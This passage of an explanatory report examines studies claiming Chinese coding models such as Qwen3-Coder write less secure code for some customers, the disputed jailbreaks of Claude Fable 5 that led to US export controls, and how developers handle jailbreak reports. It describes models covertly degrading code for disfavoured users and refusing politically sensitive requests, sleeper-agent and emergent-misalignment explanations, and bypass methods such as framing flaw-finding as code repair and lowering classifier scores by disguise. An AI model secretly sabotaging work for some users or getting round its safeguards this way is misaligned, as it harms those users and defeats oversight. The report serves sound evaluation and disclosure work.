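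In the webinar, the researcher softened the claim to "every time or almost every time". He also seemed to say that Booz Allen reported only the refusals that followed this pattern. If so, the reported refusals were certain to show it. Two of the requests about China have no Russian counterpart. One of them, for an app for Chinese whistleblowers, closely resembles the example Booz Allen prints with its refusal chart.

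Three of the Chinese models refused far more often than Claude, which agrees with CrowdStrike's finding on Falun Gong. The refusal rate of DeepSeek's newer model was much closer to Claude's than to MiniMax's. But a user can see a refusal and switch to another model, so refusals are a different problem from code that is secretly weaker.

### Olejnik's criticism and the developers' silence

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He thought the prompts were unnatural because a real government agent would be unlikely to tell a model that they worked for the FBI. He also thought there was too little evidence to establish a cause or to generalise to Chinese models as a class.

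A model could learn who the customer is from a prompt or from the project's files. In Booz Allen's webinar, the researcher said that developers at start-ups quite often mention that their code is for a federal contract. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, gave Fox News a better explanation, which doesn't depend on what developers type. A coding agent reads whatever is in the project, and the licence notice at the top of a file may name the company or agency that owns it. Nobody has measured how often models identify customers this way, or whether a licence notice has the same effect as a system prompt.

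Olejnik's second point is harder to answer. One of the four Chinese models showed no change and another changed by 5%, with no margin of error for either. Most of the study's evidence against "Chinese models" comes from Qwen3-Coder.

How Booz Allen accessed the models could also matter. Its report lists both online services and local copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online. Heim said models used online may be more prone to bias.

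None of the four Chinese developers responded to Fox News, and Alibaba's Qwen team hadn't publicly answered the later Hirundo study by 1 November 2026, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community. Without the developers' account of how they trained these models, outsiders lack the most direct way to find out what causes the gaps, but the developers' silence doesn't make the claims more likely to be true.

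### Hirundo's exploit tests

The fourth test used working attacks instead of the judge's opinion. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service thousands of times, changing only the customer's name in the system prompt. The service let users register, log in and store a secret. Hirundo built 190 applications for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. It then attacked each application with the ready-made exploits from BaxBench.

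Hirundo's headline figures are relative increases of 19%, 28% and 27%. The absolute rates, which *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* also reports, are easier to interpret. The intervals below follow from those rates and the number of applications:

| Comparison | Applications that failed | Gap, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US or Chinese defence contractor: an attack succeeded | 70% or 59% | 11 points (1 to 21) |
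| US contractor or neutral customer, both with a request for secure code: an attack succeeded | 74% or 59% | 15 points (2 to 28) |
| Hong Kong group or neutral customer: any user could read everyone's secrets | Nearly half or about a third | Exact rates not given |

Hirundo describes all three gaps as statistically significant, and the two with exact rates barely are. The true difference between the American and Chinese contractors could be anywhere from one to 21 percentage points. The second comparison is even less certain because it had only 70 applications for the American contractor and 140 for the neutral customers.

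Each of the three headline results also compares a different pair of customers. With four customer types and two failure types, Hirundo had 12 possible comparisons before it added the request for secure code. This is a milder version of CrowdStrike's problem. Chance alone wouldn't usually produce three significant results from so few comparisons, although the results aren't fully independent because some use the same applications.

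Hirundo chose the task from 11 candidates because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial. If all 190 applications per customer were new, this choice doesn't distort the rates for that task. But the other ten tasks showed less clear gaps, so the average effect across everyday programming is probably smaller than 11 points. The American and Hong Kong customers were also deliberately extreme cases.

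Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the baseline was poor as well. The Chinese contractor, supposedly the favoured customer, still got an application that an attacker could break into 59% of the time. Anyone who uses this model's code needs to check it thoroughly, and a thorough check should catch many of the extra flaws too. (The rates aren't comparable with BaxBench's leaderboard, because Hirundo counted every application that could register users and log them in, including those that would fail the full functional tests.)

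Despite these limits, Hirundo has the best evidence so far that a customer's name can affect the security of the code a model writes. CrowdStrike's gap could have arisen because the model judging the code reacted to its style. That can't explain Hirundo's result for Qwen3-Coder, which was measured by whether exploits worked.

### Does the retrained model prove the cause?

Hirundo also retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, then repeated the tests. None of the three gaps remained significant. Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the model's weights and that removing the political alignment removes it.

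The first conclusion is true but not very informative. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt, so any real difference in the output had to come from the weights. CrowdStrike had already tested R1 this way and reached the same conclusion about its refusals.

The second conclusion, that retraining closed the gap, needs more evidence. Hirundo has to show that the gap changed, and a significant result before retraining followed by a non-significant one afterward doesn't establish that. Suppose the gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to zero. If the retrained model also built 190 applications per customer, the 11-point change would have a standard error of about seven points. If retraining had no effect, chance would still produce a change that large about one time in nine.

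Retraining also changes behavior it doesn't target, so any further training of this kind might have shifted how the model responds to customers' names. Hirundo could check this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on an unrelated subject.

Hirundo's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports, in a further comparison in its appendix, that even after political retraining the model wrote significantly weaker code for the US defence contractor than for the neutral customer, a football club. Hirundo interprets this as the bias shifting from the customer's country to its type of organisation. But some of the original gap may also have had nothing to do with politics.

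Hirundo has a commercial interest in the answer because it fixes models for organisations that run them. It announced patches for 17 more models in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026). Hirundo did publish the retrained Qwen3-Coder, so anyone can compare it with the original.

### Sabotage, side effect or artefact?

The most alarming explanation is that Chinese developers deliberately trained their models to sabotage certain customers. Researchers call a model that behaves normally until it meets a trigger a sleeper agent. Heim noted that Anthropic has shown such a model can be made, but he found it "pretty implausible" that the Chinese developers had done this with these triggers. CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely, Booz Allen said it had no proof of intent, and Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't show whether the training was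 deliberate. Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", although Booz Allen had written that it saw no models inserting backdoors.

The flaws don't look much like sabotage. A saboteur would presumably want a reliable weakness that others wouldn't find, but these models produced somewhat more of the ordinary mistakes they make for everyone, which any criminal could exploit. This isn't conclusive, since a saboteur could also easily deny a small increase in ordinary mistakes.

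CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the weaker code is a side effect of training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers may train a model to respond negatively to certain subjects. The model might then behave badly in other ways when those subjects come up, such as writing worse code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. Heim also thought a side effect was the most likely cause, and expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

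Booz Allen's results show no clear link between a model's political training and the rise in its vulnerability score, though one might expect a link if the training were the cause. MiniMax refused more of the politically sensitive requests than any other model, but its vulnerability score rose by only 20%. Kimi refused a third of them, and its score didn't rise. Five models are too few to settle the matter, and refusals are a crude measure of political training.

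Booz Allen's researchers propose a more specific mechanism. When the customer was a US agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. The evidence for this mechanism is limited because the reasoning was visible for DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, whose scores changed little or moderately, but only partly visible for Qwen3-Coder, whose scores changed the most.

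CrowdStrike and Booz Allen may already have the data for a better test, because both included the Islamic State among their triggers. If Western models also write weaker code for that customer, the cause is probably a general reaction to customers that a model has learned to treat as objectionable, rather than something specific to Chinese politics. Neither company has published the result.

The remaining possibility is that the tests themselves produced the gaps. This is still a serious explanation for DeepSeek-R1, because the published gap is about as large as the largest of 120 results would be by chance. Booz Allen gives too little detail to rule it out for Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo's result on the same family of models can't be a judge's error, but it could be partly luck. It seems more likely than not that some customers' names make Qwen3-Coder's code modestly less secure, probably as a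 side effect of training. There is much less reason to believe this of DeepSeek's models, and none of the studies justifies the claim for Chinese models in general.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent test of Hirundo's result by 1 November 2026, although the model, the retrained version and the BaxBench attacks are all public. A test with about 300 applications per customer would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap, if the testers chose the comparison in advance. Farinha paid 39 cents per application to run BaxBench, and at that price a test with two customers would cost roughly $230. Testers could then repeat it on the tasks that Hirundo didn't choose.

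## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was said to be jailbroken?

In June 2026, Amazon and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Pliny posted screenshots, which Anthropic disputed. Amazon took its findings to the US government, which imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for 19 days. Amazon hasn't published the report that started most of the dispute, so the claims are harder to check than Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, which anyone can rerun because the model and the attacks are public.

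The safeguards mattered because Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards completely could use those same abilities. At launch on 9 June, Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 for some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without the fallback, and that Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first.

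### Pliny the Liberator's screenshots

Soon after the launch, Pliny, who is known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny used several AI agents to obtain information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny published screenshots and what they said was Fable 5's system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. Overcoming a refusal doesn't disable the classifiers, because they run separately. Anthropic had also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content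 past the safeguards.

Anthropic's claim about the model is plausible, since Opus 4.8 answers some requests instead of Fable 5. But only Anthropic has the logs, and SecurityWeek doesn't report which outputs came from another model. Pliny and Anthropic could settle the question by giving the complete conversations and the logs to someone both sides trust.

Anthropic is right that the classifiers are separate, but its definition of a jailbreak is narrow. Its spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. But Anthropic counts trained refusals among Fable 5's defences, so someone who overcomes them has bypassed one layer of protection even if the others hold. That layer may matter more for a subject like psychological manipulation, which isn't among the areas Axios lists for rerouting.

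The system prompt adds little to Pliny's case because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security risk. On the public evidence, Pliny probably got past some trained refusals, but nothing shows that the classifiers failed or that an attacker gained anything.

### From Amazon's report to the export controls

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

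Accounts of what happened on Friday conflict on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), a source familiar with Anthropic also said that nobody had mentioned such a threat before.

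Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

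Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call on which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company couldn't keep the model available under this order, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
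| 11 June | Amazon shares its report with the government |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials, and security experts publish an open letter |
| 26 June | The government lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

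Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards. The government may have trusted its users more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed access only for the organisations he had listed, their foreign employees and Anthropic's.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report and described it publicly. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerabilities, and she created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but found flaws when the researchers asked it to repair the same code.

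The researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly listed flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. The planted flaws make the test more informative because the models couldn't have recalled them from training. However, Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. The test therefore doesn't show whether the technique would have worked on the difficult, undiscovered flaws that made people worry about Mythos.

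Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris instead describes scripts for testing the repairs, which took several more manual steps to produce. Both may be describing the same code. One way to test a repair is to run an attack that worked before and check that it now fails, so the test can also work as an exploit. Moussouris told the Examiner that the scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw can be exploited.

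Repairing code is ordinary defensive work, but a model has to find a flaw before fixing it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in somebody else's program.

### Anthropic's tests of other models

Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws to find out whether Amazon's technique had unlocked anything special. Many less capable models could find the flaws, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The other five were GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

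The result for Haiku 4.5 is the most informative because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, an attacker had little reason to trick Fable 5 into writing it.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, and its post omits the prompts, the number of attempts, the outputs and how much help the other models had. A model given the location of a flaw has an easier task than one that must search a whole project. Amazon or Anthropic could publish the test code at little risk, since the flaws were either public or artificial, and then anyone could repeat the comparison.

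Other experts agree with Anthropic, but they haven't published comparable tests either. In July, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs. The open letter's signatories also named several models that could do similar work.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic published its first account on the evening of the order, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Its account of 30 June makes the same central argument but differs in several details:

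| Subject | 12 June | 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the report | Not named | Amazon |
| Flaws found | A small number, all minor and previously known | "A number of software vulnerabilities" |
| Exploit code | Not mentioned | One demonstration |
| Models that could do the same | Other public models, with only GPT-5.5 named | Three named for finding the flaws, eight for the exploit |
| View of the bypass | A potential narrow jailbreak | A borderline case within the safety margin |
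| Response | Objected to the withdrawal and called it a misunderstanding | Trained a new classifier to block the technique |

The most important difference is the exploit code. Anthropic has since listed exploit development among the activities Fable 5's classifiers should block, so someone who read only the June 12 statement would think the finding was milder than it was.

Anthropic may not have known about the exploit code when it wrote its first statement. It wrote the statement within hours, when the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the demonstration described in the statement may not have covered everything in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. If that was Amazon's report, Anthropic probably knew about the exploit code and left it out.

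"Previously known" is also slightly misleading if it refers to the whole report, because the models couldn't have read about the flaws the researchers planted. Neither point undermines Anthropic's comparison with other models, which also covered the exploit.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the finding was a borderline case depends on how it sets its classifiers. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

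To see how a margin works, suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and clearly harmful requests score at least 80. If it blocks everything from 75 up, an attacker can get a request that scores 80 past it by disguising the request well enough to lower its score by 10 points. Blocking everything from 40 up stops the same disguise, but it also blocks the harmless requests that score between 40 and 75.

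A margin also means some jailbreaks get through without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor and says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June was minor.

The list of permitted and blocked uses that Anthropic published in July provides a way to check this. What Fable 5 did in Amazon's test seems to fall into three of its categories:

| What Fable 5 did | Closest category | Should the classifiers block it? |
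| --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired simple or known flaws | Benign use | No |
| Found flaws that other models can find | Low-risk dual use | Often, because of the safety margin |
| Wrote code demonstrating an exploit | High-risk dual use | Yes |

The first two rows support Anthropic's description. The exploit code is harder to fit into the margin, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits and lists exploit development as high-risk. The list makes an exception for easy targets only when the model is finding vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's own categories, the safeguards probably let through one thing they should have stopped. Anthropic could reply that the code only tested a repair, or that an exploit every other model can write isn't really high-risk.

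### Does a bypass matter if other models can do the same?

Anthropic argues that an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into an answer that GPT-5.5 would give anyway. This argument is convincing for the outputs in Amazon's report. The administration seems to have accepted a similar standard, since an official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that standard, a bypass matters if it unlocks Mythos-level skills, and nothing public shows that Amazon's did.

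The main objection is that a safeguard failed. Security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable 5's restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". thezvi compares the objection to worrying about a bear that has escaped and eaten only two flowers, because the cage no longer works even though the bear hasn't hurt anyone. thezvi accepts this reasoning in general but doesn't think a safeguard failed here, because repairing code is what the model is for.

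Amazon's tasks were too easy for Anthropic's comparison to show what Fable 5 can do that other models can't, since all eight models could write the same exploit. The comparison shows that the outputs in the report were harmless, but it doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on a harder target.

thezvi proposes an experiment that could answer this. Testers would take valuable real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would then try Amazon's technique on Fable 5, while others tried to find the flaw with the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did much better, the technique would have released some of Mythos's special skills.

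One failed attempt wouldn't be enough, because even if Fable 5 failed on 20 such flaws, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The testers would also need the original June classifier, since the current one blocks the technique. Anthropic could run the experiment with an outside reviewer, but no such result is public.

Another limit of comparing models is that if every developer can excuse a bypass by pointing to its competitors, nobody has to ask whether the level of capability they share is already dangerous. A government might reasonably decide that it is, but that would be a reason to restrict all the models at that level, and the June order covered only two models from one company.

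A safeguard therefore probably failed in a small way, and attackers probably gained nothing from the outputs Amazon reported. That was a good reason to repair the classifier and test the technique on harder targets, perhaps with Fable 5 offline for a few days. Withdrawing Mythos 5 made little sense, because its vetted users already had access to the skills that Fable 5's safeguards restricted.

### The new classifier

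Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figures are right, her first prediction was wrong. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle others. A persistent attacker might also get through eventually, unless repeated attempts all fail for the same reason or Anthropic's monitoring catches the attacker first.

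Moussouris was right about the second part, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The weaker Opus 4.8 then answers the flagged requests. In her July post, Moussouris complained that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She also pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they cannot avoid the extra blocks.

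Anthropic hasn't published the false-alarm rate, but even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose that in one day 100,000 people ask Fable 5 to repair code, and ten of them are attackers. A classifier that stops 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would stop about ten attackers and interrupt about 1,000 programmers.

Some of this downside is unavoidable as long as attackers and defenders can send identical requests, although a later request to turn the repair into an attack could reveal a difference between them.

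The only outside verdict on the new safeguards comes through Anthropic, which says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own account of the tests isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts it made or whether it tried Amazon's technique. If Anthropic reports this accurately, CAISI praised the old safeguards even though it belongs to the department that had restricted the model.

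### The administration's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, defended the order on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. His account is at least partly second-hand, since he was describing what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

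Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and then dismissing a bypass as minor. The accusation has some merit. Anthropic had said publicly that the safeguards were what made Fable 5 safe to release, so it had reason to expect officials to take a reported failure seriously. On the night of 11 June, those officials had a report from a major cloud company and calls from several others, and they couldn't yet know how much the technique could do.

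Even thezvi, who considers the finding trivial, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. A future request might be better founded, and it would help if companies were used to complying. Anthropic's later fix also shows that it could do something about the technique, although the fix left ordinary users worse off.

The case for the order itself is weaker, because the government hasn't shown its evidence. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They wanted a reply by 26 June, but no public answer is known. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on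 AI models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent process with clear rules (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group had used the technique. Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations. thezvi cites a later Verge report that the suspicion came from confusion with a separate incident some weeks earlier.

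### Amazon, Moussouris and the open letter

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to a Financial Times article that thezvi quotes, and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. It also sells competing AI models. A setback for Fable 5 might help those models, but it would hurt Amazon's investment and its cloud customers, so Amazon's interests don't give a clear reason to distrust the report.

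It is also unclear why Amazon tested the model. Politico's source said the government had asked for feedback, while a WIRED reporter's source said Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it keeps those conversations private.

Reports conflict on what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. A White House official told WIRED that Jassy had called the treasury secretary about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. The Financial Times' sources said he had raised broader concerns about advanced models. thezvi suspects that the finding sounded more alarming as executives and officials passed it on without the technical details. That is plausible, but confirming it would require records of the calls.

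Moussouris has the expertise to judge the report and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and a company in a dispute is unlikely to choose someone it expects to disagree with it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking said officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on what the researchers did, and no one with access to the report has publicly contradicted her description of it. A second reviewer chosen by Amazon or the government would still be useful.

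About 100 security professionals signed the open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised the letter, and the signatories included employees of Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They are well placed to judge whether defenders need models that repair code, but according to Moussouris they hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures add little evidence about what the researchers found.

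The signatories also went further than Anthropic, writing that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. If the signatories were right, Fable 5's cyber safeguards would be largely pointless. To defend itself, Anthropic needs only the narrower claim that Amazon's technique didn't unlock the model's special skills.

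### After the controls

The government never conceded that it had misread the report. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 in June, he wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when he lifted the remaining controls, he referred to the risks that the models "now" presented. Both statements suggest that Anthropic had fixed a real problem. Anthropic maintains that the problem was always minor, and the new classifier is consistent with both accounts.

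Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, and it opened a programme for outsiders to report them.

Other developers soon faced similar restrictions. By 26 June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for such models in early August but didn't publish it. Developers outside the process therefore can't tell what standard a model has to meet or whether a bypass like Amazon's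 would count against it.

In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using a model called Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In November it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, though the pause doesn't show that Amazon's finding was serious.

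## How do developers receive, rate and dispute reports?

Amazon took its Fable 5 finding to the US government. Testers without Amazon's connections usually have to go to the developer, which decides whether a report counts, how serious it is and when the tester may publish it. The developer therefore judges its own product, often by criteria outsiders can't see.

### From submission to publication

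Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain project file makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command without asking the user. The researcher can report this through Anthropic's public bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. Under the rules that Anthropic published in May 2026, the report goes through six steps:

1. The researcher submits one flaw per report, with steps that reproduce it and a working demonstration. Researchers must also test from a HackerOne email address and put their username in every request.
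2. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and checks whether the rules cover it. If several people report the same flaw, only the first complete report earns a reward.
3. Anthropic's staff try to reproduce the flaw. A report that is too vague for this earns nothing.
4. Anthropic decides, at its sole discretion, whether a vulnerability exists.
5. Anthropic repairs the flaw as far as it can.
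6. The researcher may publish after Anthropic has confirmed this in writing.

The email address and username let Anthropic match a report to its logs, so it and the reporter are less likely to argue about which model or product produced the result.

The researcher in this example would probably earn nothing. Anthropic was already working on a broader fix for commands that get around Claude Code's permission prompt, and warned that it would probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates. A researcher whose report is closed this way still doesn't know when the fix will reach users.

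Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but its rules set no deadline for the written confirmation and only refer researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that security researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and then published. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

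Jailbreaks are harder to reproduce than ordinary software flaws because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a developer that tries it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it work. It would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer's reply that it couldn't reproduce a jailbreak therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

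Jailbreaks are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer retrains a classifier or the model, then has to check that the change also stops reworded versions and doesn't block too many harmless requests. Even after a good repair, other jailbreaks may still work. Research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

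### Which failures can testers report?

Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in its software and systems, but not jailbreaks or other problems with what a model writes. The company has separate channels for some jailbreaks, including its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers, and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric.

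According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026:

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can take part | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in its software and systems | Anyone not under US sanctions | Yes |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Up to $35,000 |
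| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | None |
| OpenAI, weapons | Jailbreaks for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Yes |

A tester who gets a coding model to write malware therefore has a proper channel for reporting it only if the model is Fable 5, and that channel offers no payment. For other Claude models, Anthropic gives an email address in its rules and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem.

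Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single response but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if Google is right that repairs take a long time, that is a poor reason not to have a channel for reporting jailbreaks.

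Prompt injection is easier to report when it leads to an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft gave the 2025 Copilot flaw a CVE number, and Cursor did the same for flaws in its editor. A vendor may still reject a report if it thinks the user accepted the risk. For example, Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't count this as a vulnerability because it holds the user who switched on the mode responsible.

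Researchers have no obvious channel for reporting insecure code written by models. Anthropic's rules don't mention it, but they put problems with model responses out of scope, and code that a model writes for a user is a response. This exclusion makes sense for a single flawed web page, which its owner can fix, but less so for a pattern across thousands of programs, such as the weaker code that CrowdStrike claims a model writes for certain customers. Only the developer can fix such a pattern, yet the researchers' main option is to publish and hope that the developer responds.

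### Secrecy and jailbreaks that work on several models

The NDAs cause trouble when a jailbreak works on more than one company's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company. But participants in its biology programme need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on an OpenAI model apparently has to ask Anthropic before warning OpenAI.

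The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, the members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use the agreement.

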